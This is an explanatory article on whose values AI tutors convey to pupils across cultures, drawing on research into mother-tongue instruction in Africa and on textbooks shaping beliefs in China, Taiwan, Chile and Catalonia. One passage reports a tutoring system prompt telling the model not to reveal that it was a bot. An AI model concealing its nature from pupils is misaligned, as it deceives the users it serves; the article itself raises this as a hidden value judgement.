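# Whose values an AI tutor teaches across languages and cultures

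## What an AI tutor is and what it means for it to teach values

An AI tutor is a large language model (LLM) set up to teach. An LLM is a program that learns to continue text from very large amounts of it, which lets it answer questions and hold a conversation. The tutor explains topics, sets exercises, gives hints and comments on a pupil's work, usually in a chat window. Pupils in many countries now use such tutors, but a few companies make most of the underlying models, and most of the text the models learn from is in English. A lesson on percentages or essay writing can therefore include assumptions from cultures far from the pupil's own, as lessons from teachers and textbooks long have.

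### What happens in a lesson

In 2025, Google and the maths platform Eedi ran a trial of an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the sessions, which give a fair idea of how an AI tutor works. The pupil answers multiple-choice questions, and a chat opens if she gets the first question of a unit wrong, such as finding the value of 2r² − 4r when r is −2. The model drafts a short question about the step she probably missed, she replies, and they continue until she is ready to try again. Human tutors checked every draft before it reached a pupil, and sent 76.4% of them after changing no more than one or two characters.

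In Benin City, Nigeria, the World Bank used a general chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, as a tutor instead of a special tutoring model. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the programme, in which pupils of about 15 practised English in twelve 90-minute after-school sessions. They worked in pairs at a shared computer. The teacher supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked round keeping pupils on task while they typed what they liked. One pupil, Omorogbe Uyiosa, says in the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* that AI can be "anything you want it to be", depending on the prompt. This is partly right, as the prompt is one of four things that shape an answer.

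An AI tutor is built on a trained model, which supplies its wording, its examples and whatever leanings training left in it. These appear in the tutor's answers unless something else in the conversation directs it otherwise.

An AI tutor also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the pupil writes anything. Eedi's contained rules to ask one question at a time, to withhold the answer and to use "only British English, British weights, and measures". Other rules had little to do with mathematics. The model was to remind rude pupils about their manners and, if they stayed rude, warn them that their teacher would be told. It was also not to reveal that it was a bot, though a human tutor was responsible for each message. Whoever wrote these rules decided that courtesy matters in a maths chat and that pupils did not need to know what had drafted the messages.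 Both decisions may be defensible, but they are value judgements that the pupil cannot see.

Writing a system prompt takes no engineering, so the author may be a company, a school platform, a ministry or a single teacher. *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively* (2026), which is about teaching premodern Japanese, includes a template that teachers can adapt to any subject by replacing the words in capitals with the course title and the kind of thing students look up, such as a formula or a date.

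Curriculum material is whatever the organisers add about the lesson. Eedi's platform added the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the mistake behind it and the pupil's predicted score. In Benin City, the sessions followed the national curriculum for English, and the prompt writers included names and customs from southern Nigeria.

The learner's message comes last. It includes her request, the language she writes in, and anything she mentions about herself, such as "I am from Nigeria", which researchers call a country label.

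Many pupils never use a purpose-built tutor and ask a general chatbot instead. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) distinguishes this kind of use from tutors that developers design for teaching, sometimes by adding examples of good teaching to the model's training. With a general chatbot, no teacher has written the instructions or supplied the lesson, so the model's defaults presumably matter more.

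### Values, framing and cultural imposition

A value is a standard for judging what is good, right or important, such as obedience to parents or personal choice. It is unclear whether a program can hold a standard at all, so *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, looks only at the text. It defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, whether stated or implied. Its opening example is a student who asks for career advice. The reply has to give some weight to money, personal fulfilment and what the family expects, even if it mentions none of these as a principle.

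By that definition, the researchers found values in all but 1.4% of 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's own model, Claude. But they had first excluded the more factual conversations, which made up over half of the original sample and probably included a good deal of homework help. They used Claude itself to identify the values, and human reviewers checked a sample.

Framing is the choice of what to mention, in what order and from whose viewpoint. It can favour one side even when every statement is true, which makes it harder to catch than a factual error.

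Cultural imposition means teaching one group's values or framings to another as if they were neutral, without the second group's knowledge or consent. A foreign textbook is hardly an imposition if its viewpoint is explicit and the school chose it after reading it. The same viewpoint comes much closer to imposition when it appears in a grammar exercise that nobody thought to check.

Values are much easier to notice and challenge when they are taught explicitly. In a civics lesson on voting or equal rights, the values are the topic. The pupil knows she is learning what someone wants her to believe, her parents can read the syllabus, and anyone can object. Lessons also teach values implicitly, often without anyone having chosen them, through the people who appear in examples, the behaviour that earns praise and the tone of a correction.

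Advice is a separate case because it can affect what the pupil does next. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put family and work dilemmas to three leading models and found their advice more individualist than local survey answers for nine of ten countries, with the widest gap for Nigeria. Writing in Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes an Indonesian friend who asked ChatGPT about a family dispute. The reply, in flawless Indonesian, recommended putting his own preferences first, speaking directly and perhaps cutting off relatives who would not respect his boundaries.

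The friend noticed the mismatch, but Barkin suspects that many people would not. Muslim viewers in Kano, in northern Nigeria, can reinterpret a Bollywood film to fit their own morals partly because they know it is Indian. A sympathetic reply in one's own language gives no such sign that it may reflect another culture's values. This argument rests on one anecdote and some media scholarship, both about adults, and does not show how often pupils would miss such a mismatch.

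### One pupil, three requests

Kemi is a fictional 14-year-old pupil who lives in Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria, speaks Yoruba at home and learns most subjects in English. One evening she asks an AI tutor to give her a word problem on percentages, tell her who invented the radio, and help her with an essay on whether a daughter should leave home to study.

Even a word problem can carry cultural assumptions. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) works through an American problem about how many dollars the tooth fairy left a girl called Sharon. When a model adapted it for Sicilian pupils, it changed Sharon to Carmela and the dollars to euros but kept the tooth fairy. The paper uses the education writer Hammond's distinction between surface culture (names, food and dress) and deep culture (the unspoken norms and worldviews that shape how people deal with each other).

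Kemi's problem could get the surface details exactly right and still convey a value. Suppose a girl earns 20,000 naira helping at a market stall and puts 15% of it towards either a phone or her little brother's school fees. The answer is 3,000 naira in both versions, and both would be marked the same way. But in the first version her earnings are her own, while in the second they belong partly to her family. One such problem hardly matters, but a few hundred in a school year might if they all favoured the same view.

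Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov and mark a Radio Day every year. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the possible answers by how much of the dispute each one includes. The tutor might present the credit as open, name a main figure and mention rivals, or give one name as settled fact, which they call erasure. They also cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who observed that several people often make the same discovery independently, so naming an inventor involves a choice. That choice can come from the model, from a textbook passage in the curriculum material, or from Kemi herself if she types "Why did Marconi invent the radio?" Neither man was Nigerian, so whichever version Kemi gets will be another country's national story.

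The essay leaves the most room for values to get in, even if the tutor offers no opinion. If the tutor follows the usual rule and only asks questions, it could ask "What does the daughter want to do with her life?" or "How will the family manage while she is away?" Both are good questions, but they send the essay in different directions. Later, when the tutor comments on a draft, it might call "she has a right to choose" a strong thesis and say that "her parents should decide" needs more support. A system prompt could correct for this with a rule to develop both sides equally, if whoever wrote it had thought of the problem. Kemi may also tell the tutor that she is the daughter in the essay, and from then on it is giving her advice.

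### The World Values Survey as a yardstick

To show that a tutor leans towards one society's values, researchers need a record of what people in different societies value. They often use the World Values Survey (WVS), an international programme that has run since 1981. Interviewers visit adults at home and put the same questionnaire, in translation, to a sample that represents the country, as WVS Indonesia explains. The seventh round, or wave, ran from 2017 to 2022, and the World Values Survey dates the eighth to 2024–2026. In Nigeria, interviewers carried out 1,237 interviews for wave 7 in December 2017 and January 2018, according to the World Values Survey's *Nigeria* (2018). The figures researchers compare with a tutor's answers to Kemi are therefore almost nine years old, and the sample included nobody her age.

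One question offers a list of eleven qualities and asks which of them, up to five, are especially important for children to learn at home. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares wave 7 answers across 24 countries, among them these:

| Country | Chose obedience | Chose independence |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 58% | 31% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 54% |
| United States | 21% | 56% |
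| China | 6% | 79% |

Studies of AI often reduce differences like these to a scale from individualism to collectivism. *VISA* (2026) defines a collectivist society as one where people belong to strong, cohesive groups that protect them in return for loyalty, and an individualist society as one that puts personal achievement and individual rights ahead of group cohesion.

The WVS is best known for a map with two axes other than this scale. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes them as traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression. Researchers who want an individualism score have to build one from WVS answers, and the result depends heavily on which answers they pick. Jeripity Venkata used questions on authority, gender, divorce, obedience and religion, and China scored 2.55 on a scale from 1 (collectivist)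 to 5 (individualist). By the independence column above, however, China looks more individualist than the United States.

National averages are a bigger problem. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. One of their examples is Nigeria, whose borders never matched cultural ones because the British created the country in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

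On Kemi's essay topic, an average can hide disagreement. WVS interviewers ask people whether they agree that university is more important for a boy than for a girl. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a page in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue, gives the raw counts for Indonesia in 2018: 1,405 people agreed and 1,790 disagreed. If the four possible answers are numbered from 1 ("agree strongly") to 4 ("strongly disagree"), the mean is 2.49, almost exactly the midpoint, though none of the four answers is in the middle. In Nigeria, UN Women's *The Levers for Change* (2023) reports that one respondent in three thought a university education more important for a boy. A tutor that offered Kemi "the Nigerian view" would have to side with some Nigerians against others.

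### What reaches the pupil, and what ought to

Which values an AI tutor conveys to a pupil, and whether she retains them, are factual questions that audits of models and experiments with learners can answer, at least in part. Whether the tutor should convey those values is a separate question that no survey can settle.

Suppose the tutor nudges Kemi towards arguing that the daughter should go. Researchers can measure how far that position is from what Nigerian adults told interviewers. To call the distance a fault, they must also assume something further, such as that a tutor should reflect majority opinion where the pupil lives. Many people who object to imported values would hesitate to accept that assumption if the majority wanted girls kept at home. It also fails to protect minorities, because a tutor that matched the national average perfectly could still impose values on Kemi if she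 or her parents disagree with most of the country. If consent separates teaching from imposition, someone has to be entitled to give it. That could be Kemi, her parents, her school, or a government that picks one company's model for its public schools, as El Salvador's has done.

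## What teaching in a foreign language does to learning

Governments were making choices for pupils long before AI tutors existed, and one of the biggest is the language of instruction. Kemi's mix of Yoruba at home and English at school is common. UNESCO's *Languages matter* (2025) estimates that 40% of children and young people worldwide have no access to education in their home language. The United Nations' *2026 theme*, a page for this year's International Mother Language Day, still gives that figure.

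The 40% figure is rough. UNESCO also describes these learners as lacking lessons in the language they speak and understand fluently, which is a different group because many children are fluent in a school language that nobody uses at home. It puts the number affected at more than 250 million, far below 40% of the world's pupils.

### Why schools use a language pupils do not speak at home

In much of Africa, teaching in a foreign language dates from colonial rule. Colonial governments wanted schools to train a small elite to help run the country, and taught them in the colonisers' languages. Laitin, Ramachandran and Walter (2016), in *Language of Instruction and Student Learning*, report that fewer than 3% of Africa's school-age children were enrolled at independence. The new states opened their schools to far more children but mostly kept the colonial languages, which the researchers attribute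 largely to inertia. By their count, no country in sub-Saharan Africa offered secondary schooling in a local language in 2016.

Many governments now start teaching children in a local language but switch to another early. Of the 31 African countries with bilingual or multilingual policies, 23 require the switch before grade 5, according to the World Education Blog (2026), run by UNESCO's monitoring team.

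The number of languages is itself a problem, because each extra language needs teachers and books, and sometimes an agreed spelling. UNESCO's guidance lists 538 languages in Nigeria and 281 in Cameroon. Worldwide, about 7,000 are in use, and schools teach in only 351 of them. Ethiopia has tried harder than most countries. Seid (2017) reports in *The Impact of Learning in Mother Tongue First* that its primary schools taught in one language in 1990 and in about 25 of the country's more than 90 languages by 2007. In its most diverse state, people spoke about 56 languages and the lower primary grades used 13.

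Many parents also want English or French. Nwoda and Ugwuanyi (2026), in *Nigeria's new English-only language policy ignores classroom and social realities*, oppose English-only schooling but accept that many Nigerian parents and students associate English with better careers and social mobility. The parents have a point, because a child who reads well in Yoruba but badly in English will struggle if secondary school, university and most office jobs require English. Seid cites the economists Angrist and Lavy for a similar worry, that mother-tongue schooling can limit pupils' job prospects by leaving them less proficient in national and international languages.

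Supporters of mother-tongue teaching need to show that children learn more while lessons are in their own language, which is hardly surprising. They also need to show that these children are no worse off once all their lessons are in English, which matters more to sceptical parents.

### Three years in Kom

Pupils who speak the school's language at home tend to do better. In upper-middle- and high-income countries, these pupils were 14% more likely to read with understanding in a 2021 international test of fourth-graders, according to World Education Blog's *Can technology help us bridge language divides for learning?* (2024). But the other children in those countries often come from migrant families, who may be poorer or new to the school system, so the gap is weak evidence of what would happen if a school changed its language.

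In a project in Boyo, in north-western Cameroon, twelve primary schools taught in Kom, the local language, for the first three years and then returned to English. Education inspectors had picked these schools because they considered them weak, and the project matched each with a nearby school of similar size and type that taught in English throughout. The schools were not assigned at random, but the two groups had almost identical results in the primary leaving exam before the project began.

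Laitin and colleagues found that the Kom pupils were ahead by 1.44 standard deviations (SD) in grade 1 and 1.11 in grade 3. An SD measures how spread out scores are, and an average pupil who gained one would end up ahead of about five-sixths of the class. Few education programmes anywhere produce effects this large. The average marks, out of 100, show where the lead was and what became of it:

| | English, Kom schools | English, comparison schools | Maths, Kom schools | Maths, comparison schools |
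|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 53 | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| Grade 3 | 42 | 23 | 52 | 24 |
| Grade 5 | 36 | 29 | 17 | 18 |

Each grade sat a test based on its own syllabus, so marks can be compared within a grade but not directly between grades. By grade 5, two years after the return to English, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.42 SD, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The published version, *The Legacy of Colonial Language Policies and Their Impact on Student Learning*, gives 0.40 to 0.60 SD. The remaining lead was in English, with none in maths. Three years of teaching in Kom did not harm the children's English and may have helped it, which is almost the reverse of what parents fear. But both groups scored so low that the researchers doubted either was learning much.

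Dropout complicates the comparison. Only 85 of the 323 Kom pupils and 39 of the 335 comparison pupils were still there in grade 5. Keeping more children in school is itself a benefit. It also means the grade 5 figures probably understate the effect of teaching in Kom, because the weakest pupils tended to leave first and more of them left the English-language schools. But with only 124 children remaining, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

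A more awkward problem is that the Kom schools received free textbooks, since no shop sold any in Kom. Parents at the comparison schools had to buy English textbooks and often did not. The Kom students may therefore have done better because they had textbooks, rather than because they were taught in Kom.

### The textbooks most pupils could not use

Laitin and colleagues answer this objection with a trial from Kenya. *Many Children Left Behind?* (Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin, 2009) studied a programme that gave the official government textbooks to randomly selected rural primary schools. Average test scores did not rise, and only pupils who had started with high marks benefited measurably.

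The likely reason is that the books were in English, most pupils' third language after their mother tongue and Swahili. Many pupils could not read them. The level of the books was also wrong for most pupils. School systems in many former colonies still follow a curriculum that their founders designed for a small elite, and a textbook at that level suits the few pupils who are keeping up with it.

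This makes it unlikely that free books alone explain the results in Boyo. But a free book in Kom is very different from one in English, because a child who speaks Kom can use it. The Cameroonian gains probably came from the language and the books together, and the study's design cannot separate their effects.

### Whether the benefit carries over to English

A randomised trial in Kenya tests the sceptical parent's question better, and its results are less encouraging. In 2013 and 2014, the Primary Math and Reading (PRIMR) Initiative taught reading in English and Kiswahili in one group of schools, and in another group used the same methods but added reading in the children's mother tongue. Piper, Zuilkowski and Ong'ele (2016), in *Implementing Mother Tongue Instruction in the Real World*, found that the mother-tongue version raised literacy in that language by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations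 on average.

*Examining the secondary effects of mother-tongue literacy instruction in Kenya* reports that pupils in this trial's mother-tongue group did no better or worse in English than those in the other PRIMR group, no better in Kiswahili, and somewhat worse in maths. The English result did not support the parents' fear. The language results also did not support the argument, often made by supporters of mother-tongue teaching, that a child who learns to read in one language can apply the skill to the next.

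The maths result is harder to interpret. One guess is that reading lessons in a third language took time from something else. Classroom observers found that teachers in the mother-tongue group used the mother tongue only slightly more in other subjects. PRIMR therefore tested an extra kind of reading lesson more than a change in the language of instruction. Unlike the Kom pupils, its pupils never got arithmetic lessons in a language they understood.

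Seid studied maths learning in Ethiopia after pupils switch to being taught in English. Pupils in the Southern Nations, Nationalities, and People's state switch in grade 5, while those in most other states switch in grade 7 or 9. Until then, children from the larger language groups learn in their mother tongue, and children from smaller groups usually learn in a second language other than English.

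Using maths tests from a 2012–13 school survey, Seid calculated how average scores differed between grades 4 and 5, separately for the two kinds of pupil. Subtracting one difference from the other shows whether the mother-tongue pupils coped better with the move to English. But they might have pulled ahead between those grades anyway. Seid therefore made the same calculation for states where nobody switches in grade 5, and subtracted that as well:

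effect = [(M₅ − M₄) − (S₅ − S₄)] in the southern state − [(M₅ − M₄) − (S₅ − S₄)] in the other states

The effect on average scores was 0.114 standard deviations in favour of pupils who began in their mother tongue over those who began in a second language, and it was stronger in rural areas. An effect of that size would move an average child past four or five classmates in a hundred.

The gain is small, but the two groups' schooling also differed much less than in Cameroon, because neither group had started in English. The result matters mainly because the opposite was possible. Seid points out that children who had already spent four years learning in a second language might have adapted more easily to another. The method assumes that, without the switch, the gap between the two kinds of pupil would have changed in the same way in every state, which nobody can check directly.

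### Why the results differ

Evans and Mendez Acosta (2020), in *Education in Africa*, reviewed 145 recent studies and concluded that mother-tongue teaching seems to produce consistent learning gains. They also describe a successful programme that combined mother-tongue teaching with teacher training, coaching, partly scripted lessons and new materials. It is hard to tell how much of such a programme's success comes from the language of teaching.

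*Making the Grade* (Kerwin and Thornton, 2018) reports a randomised trial of two versions of the Northern Uganda Literacy Project in 38 government schools, in a region where 99% of the pupils spoke Leblango at home. Twelve schools got the full programme in their first-grade classes, fourteen got a cheaper version and twelve got neither. The full programme taught reading and writing entirely in Leblango, using phonics, scripted lessons and a slower pace than the standard curriculum. Experienced trainers ran residential courses for the teachers and visited their classrooms. After one year, pupils in the full programme scored 0.64 SD higher in reading and 0.45 SD higher in writing than pupils in the schools that got neither version.

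The cheaper version cut the cost per pupil by more than 60%. It dropped the writing slates and wall clocks, left the training to government employees and reduced the number of visits. Teachers still taught overwhelmingly in Leblango. But the gain in reading fell to a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD, and pupils did about 0.3 SD worse at writing sentences than those who had no programme. Kerwin and Thornton could not isolate a cause, and the differences they observed in how teachers and pupils behaved individually explained very little. One possible cause is the loss of the slates, which let every child practise writing in classes of more than 100.

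In other programmes, teachers do not always use the language the policy calls for. In the Kenyan trial, Piper and colleagues report that many educators did not speak the mother tongue they were supposed to teach in, some communities resisted mother-tongue teaching, and some areas were too linguistically mixed for one local language to suit everyone. Uganda's official policy calls for local languages in the first three grades, yet many teachers use English. A comparison of "mother-tongue" and "English" schools can therefore be a comparison of schools that both use a mixture.

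Results also depend on what the test measures and in which language. A reading test in the mother tongue favours a programme that teaches reading in that language, so PRIMR looks successful on that test but disappointing on the English one. In maths, a child who can subtract may still get a question wrong because she cannot read it.

Early gains can also shrink over time, which is known as fade-out. UNESCO's guidance cites the education researcher Jim Cummins, who distinguishes conversational language from the academic language of lessons and textbooks. Children can learn conversational language in one to three years. Academic language takes five to seven years for those who have had some schooling in their mother tongue, and seven to ten for those who have had none, some of whom never acquire it. By these figures, if schools switch languages after three years, most children will not yet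 be able to follow a lesson properly, even if they can hold a conversation.

UNESCO recommends at least five years of teaching in the first language, and Laitin and colleagues suspect that Cameroon's pupils needed much more than three years. Assessments in Ethiopia in 2000 and 2008 fit this view, since pupils taught in their first language for eight years did better than those taught in it for four or six. But regions chose their own policies, and the ones that chose eight years may have differed in other ways.

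The usual objection to doing all this properly is cost. UNESCO considers this concern largely unsubstantiated, because lower dropout and less grade repetition can repay the initial expense. But the full programme in Uganda cost about $15 per pupil per year, and extending it to the whole language area would have taken more than a quarter of the area's primary education budget. Much of that money would go on good training and support, which English lessons also need.

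### Nigeria's return to English

International organisations largely favour teaching children in the language they speak at home. The World Bank's *Teaching young children in the language they speak at home is essential* (2021) links teaching in an unfamiliar language to more dropout, more repeated grades and less learning. Nigeria seemed to agree. Its policy had allowed for teaching in the mother tongue or the local community's language up to the third year of primary school, and in 2022 the government extended this to all of primary school.

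In November 2025, Nigeria's education minister, Tunji Alausa, cancelled the mother-tongue teaching policy with immediate effect and made English the language of instruction from pre-primary classes to university, Abubakar reports in *Nigeria cancels mother-tongue teaching in primary schools and reverts to English*. Nwoda and Ugwuanyi were still arguing against the new rule in October 2026, so it appears to remain in force. They note that Ghana, by contrast, is making mother-tongue teaching compulsory.

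Alausa called the decision evidence-based. According to Global Voices' *Nigeria scraps mother tongue education policy* (2025), he pointed to mass failure in school-leaving and university entrance exams in the regions that had used mother tongues most, and blamed 15 years of such teaching. This evidence is weak because pupils who sat those exams in 2025 had finished primary school before the 2022 policy existed, and could have experienced only the earlier one. Regions also differ in poverty, insecurity, overcrowding and teacher quality, all of which Nwoda and Ugwuanyi mention as causes of poor results. Arise News' *NAL slams cancellation of National Language Policy, urges mother tongue education restoration* reports that the Nigerian Academy of Letters condemned the reversal as a dismissal of decades of research.

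The critics' case also has a gap, because Nigeria never really tried the 2022 policy. Many of its languages have no settled written form, books were scarce and few teachers had the training. Nwoda and Ugwuanyi concede this. They argue that mother-tongue teaching will fail without trained teachers and books, and that English-only teaching will also fail children who are still learning English. Evidence from Uganda and Cameroon appears to support both claims, which suggests that no cheap policy will work.

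### What carries over to an AI tutor

A tutor that works only in English has much in common with the Kenyan textbooks. It will probably help most the pupils who already read English well, because they can follow its explanations. Unlike a book, it can use simpler words when a confused pupil asks, but she has to notice that she is confused and be able to say so in English. Cummins's distinction matters here too, since Kemi could chat easily with a tutor and still not follow its explanation of compound interest.

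Some of the obstacles in the African programmes do not apply to software. A tutor can use Yoruba with one pupil and Hausa with the next, which no teacher of a mixed class can do for everyone. The school does not have to find and train a speaker of each language or print books in it. The tutor can also switch languages within a lesson, explaining percentages to Kemi in Yoruba and then setting the problem in English, the language of her exam. A UNICEF study that Nwoda and Ugwuanyi cite found that Nigerian teachers already moved frequently between English and their pupils' languages, but without a common plan, so what a child got depended on her teacher.

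A Nigerian government report found that many pupils understood spoken Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba but struggled to read it, because nobody had systematically taught them to. Those children may find a chat window in Yoruba little easier than one in English, so they would need a tutor that talks. If a language has no agreed word for "denominator", the tutor has to borrow or invent one. Models are also weaker in many languages than in English, so a pupil who switches from English may get an explanation that is easier to understand but less reliable.

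In Uganda, the cheaper programme kept the language of instruction but cut back the support around it, and most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that software in the right language may not be enough, and that an AI tutor without a trained teacher nearby might also lose much of the benefit. The parallel is loose, because all four studies of mother-tongue teaching covered primary pupils, many of them just learning to read, with human teachers in ordinary classrooms. An effect of 1.4 SD in a Cameroonian first grade can't be used to predict how much a 14-year-old would learn from a chatbot.

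Someone also has to decide which language the tutor uses. Eedi's system prompt specified British English, which nobody in a UK maths class would notice. A Nigerian school that followed the current policy would presumably set its tutor to English too, and many parents would approve, even if their children learned less from it. The choice of language may also affect how pupils see themselves and their community. Whatever the school's rule, Kemi can write to a general chatbot in Yoruba on her own phone, and it will usually reply in Yoruba.

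## What school language and curriculum content do to pupils' beliefs

Governments choose school languages and textbooks partly to influence what pupils believe. It is hard to tell whether this works, because a new curriculum often coincides with a new government, a war or an economic boom, any of which could change young people's views by itself. Pupils who agree with their textbooks may also have got those opinions from their parents or television. To isolate the school's effect, researchers need to compare pupils who had different lessons but otherwise similar lives.

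### China's new politics textbooks

China gave researchers such a comparison when it replaced the politics textbooks in its senior high schools between 2004 and 2010. The head of the committee that rewrote them predicted that the new textbooks would "influence an entire generation of young people". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction in *Curriculum and ideology*.

The new books kept much of the old material but changed how they presented the state. They described the government's authority as resting on the rule of law, encouraged citizens to take part in politics under the Communist Party's leadership, and blamed unregulated markets for inequality and instability. Uses of the word "election" rose from 2 to 120, while uses of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67.

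Provinces switched in different years, and only pupils who were just starting senior high school got the new books. Those a year ahead of them kept the old ones and sat an entrance exam based on them. Suppose one province switched in 2008 and another in 2010. Pupils who started in 2007 used the old books in both provinces, while those who started in 2008 used the new books only in the first. If trust in officials rose more between these two year groups in the first province than in the second, the extra rise is the estimated effect of the books. The researchers made all such comparisons at once with this equation:

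answer = γ (year group) + δ (province) + β × (new curriculum) + ε

Here γ covers whatever a year group has in common across the country, and δ covers lasting differences between provinces. The new curriculum term is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the rest, so β is the effect of the books. The error term ε covers the remaining differences between individuals.

Like Seid's comparison in Ethiopia, the method assumes that opinion in the groups being compared would have moved in parallel without the reform. The provinces did not switch in random order; richer ones tended to go first. But attitudes hardly moved towards the government's position before the switch, then jumped with the first year group to use the new books. Adjusting for provincial income barely changed most of the results.

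In spring 2013, the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces. About 94% picked out the textbook cover that the researchers expected from their province and starting year, so the reform had reached the classrooms. The main results were:

| Attitude or behaviour | Difference with the new books | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
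| Trust in government officials | +0.25 SD | Yes |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | +0.16 SD | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 SD | Yes |
| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | +0.16 SD | No, but close |
| Scepticism about the market economy | +9 percentage points | Yes |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 SD | No |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 SD | No |
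| Avoiding shares and bonds | +0.21 SD | Yes |
| Voting and other political activity | +0.08 SD | No |

The government had wanted all these attitudes to strengthen, but support for the environment fell, perhaps because students thought that protecting it would slow economic growth.

The size of an effect can also be expressed as a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who accept a message among those who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Without the new books, roughly 36 students in 100 would have preferred a market economy to any other system. The books changed the minds of about 9 of them, a persuasion rate of 24%. The median across all the questions was 8%, though more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. In a VoxEU summary of an earlier draft, the researchers put the overall figure at about 20%. Even the 8% median is at the top of the 3–8% range that another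 study estimated for Fox News.

The researchers asked mostly for personal opinions, in questions unlike those in the exam, to reduce the chance that students would repeat what the exam had taught them to say. The answers varied widely, and 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 out of 5 or lower. Trust also rose among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less. Trust in banks, foreign investors, charities and people in general did not rise, so the books had not just made students more trusting in general. Some students may still have learned which opinions were safe to express. The researchers point out that this would matter too, since it affects what people are willing to debate in public.

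The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which fits their greater doubts about markets. They were no more likely to have worked with students from ethnic minorities. They were slightly more politically active, but the difference could be due to chance. Undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to be politically active, and the first-years had arrived after the city's last local election.

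Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later questioned 347 students who had not, and found effects in the same direction on eight of twelve measures, but doubts about unrestricted democracy went down instead of up. The main findings are also less certain under a stricter test that allows for similarities among students from the same province. The p-value for trust in officials rises from 0.006 to 0.062, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, while the p-value for the belief that China is democratic stays below it. Cantoni and colleagues say that this does not affect their conclusions. The Chinese study is good evidence that textbooks can change opinions, but its exact figures are less secure.

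### Textbooks in Taiwan and Chile

In September 1997, Taiwan introduced junior high school textbooks with a new perspective on the island's history. Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, compared people who had started school just before and just after the change. Those who studied the new books were more likely to consider themselves only Taiwanese rather than both Taiwanese and Chinese. The effect was larger in neighbourhoods where fewer people identified as Taiwanese, which suggests that a textbook matters more when pupils are not already hearing the same thing at home.

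In a later reform, in 2006, Taiwan's high schools separated the island's history from China's and gave it more space, to strengthen Taiwanese identity. Hong and Lyu report in *Not Always a Panacea* that pupils' Chinese identity grew stronger as well as their Taiwanese identity. This is probably because the lessons made pupils curious about the question of identity, and they looked for information about both.

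Chile's military junta rewrote the school curriculum after its 1973 coup. Argote and Voytas (2025) compared people who were just young enough to study it with people who had just missed it. Decades later, those who had studied it were less likely to call themselves left-wing, but no more likely to call themselves right-wing, according to PoliSciData's *Pinochet's School Curriculum Reduced Left Identification for Decades*. Some seem to have lost interest in politics altogether. Governments can evidently influence pupils' beliefs through textbooks, though not always in the way they intend.

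### Catalan in Catalonia's schools

Unlike the Chinese reform, which changed what schools taught, Catalonia's best-known reform changed the language they taught in. Under Franco, who ruled Spain until 1975, schools in Catalonia taught only in Spanish. A 1983 law gradually made Catalan the main language of instruction. About half the population spoke Spanish as a first language, so many children now had lessons in a language they did not use at home.

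Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013) found in *Education, language and identity* that people who had spent more years under the new system felt more Catalan, apparently even when their parents were not of Catalan origin. Their political preferences also differed. Some scholars have cited the study as evidence that the conflict over Catalan independence began in schools.

Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025) re-examined the question in *Bilingual Education and Identity* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The earlier study, by Clots-Figueras and Masella, used a single survey from 2001. In a single survey, a person's year of birth determines both their age and how many years of Catalan schooling they could have had. If 25-year-olds feel more Catalan than 45-year-olds, the cause could be their schooling or their age. Clots-Figueras and Masella separated the two by assuming that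 identity changes with age along a particular, rather flexible curve. When Caminal and colleagues fitted a simpler curve to the same data, the effect of schooling practically disappeared.

They also objected to how the earlier study measured identity. One of its two measures counted everyone who felt at least as Catalan as Spanish, which was 87% of the sample. Someone who goes from feeling more Spanish to feeling equally Spanish and Catalan therefore counts as a gain for Catalan identity, although the change might just as well mean that society has become less divided.

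For their own estimate, the researchers combined surveys of 18,081 people from 2014 to 2020, which let them compare people born in the same year at different ages. Ten years of bilingual schooling reduced the share who felt "only Catalan" by about 5 percentage points, from 38% among people who had left school too early for the reform. It made no difference among native Catalan speakers, but reduced the share among native Spanish speakers by 9 points, from 15%.

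One possible explanation is a backlash in which Spanish-speaking families worked harder to pass on their own identity because the school no longer supported it. A milder explanation is that pupils may have come to see Catalan as everyone's language, so they could learn it without taking on an identity. The new surveys also cover the years of the independence crisis, when a question about feeling Catalan was far more politically charged than in 2001. But this difference in timing does not make the earlier finding sound, because that finding did not hold in its own data.

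Neither study can separate the effect of language from the effects of everything that came with it. The reform followed a dictatorship that had banned Catalan from public life, and the regional government also launched a Catalan television channel and a radio station. Cantoni and colleagues point out that what schools taught changed too. If Catalan identity had grown, nobody could have said whether the cause was hearing mathematics in Catalan or reading a different account of Spanish history.

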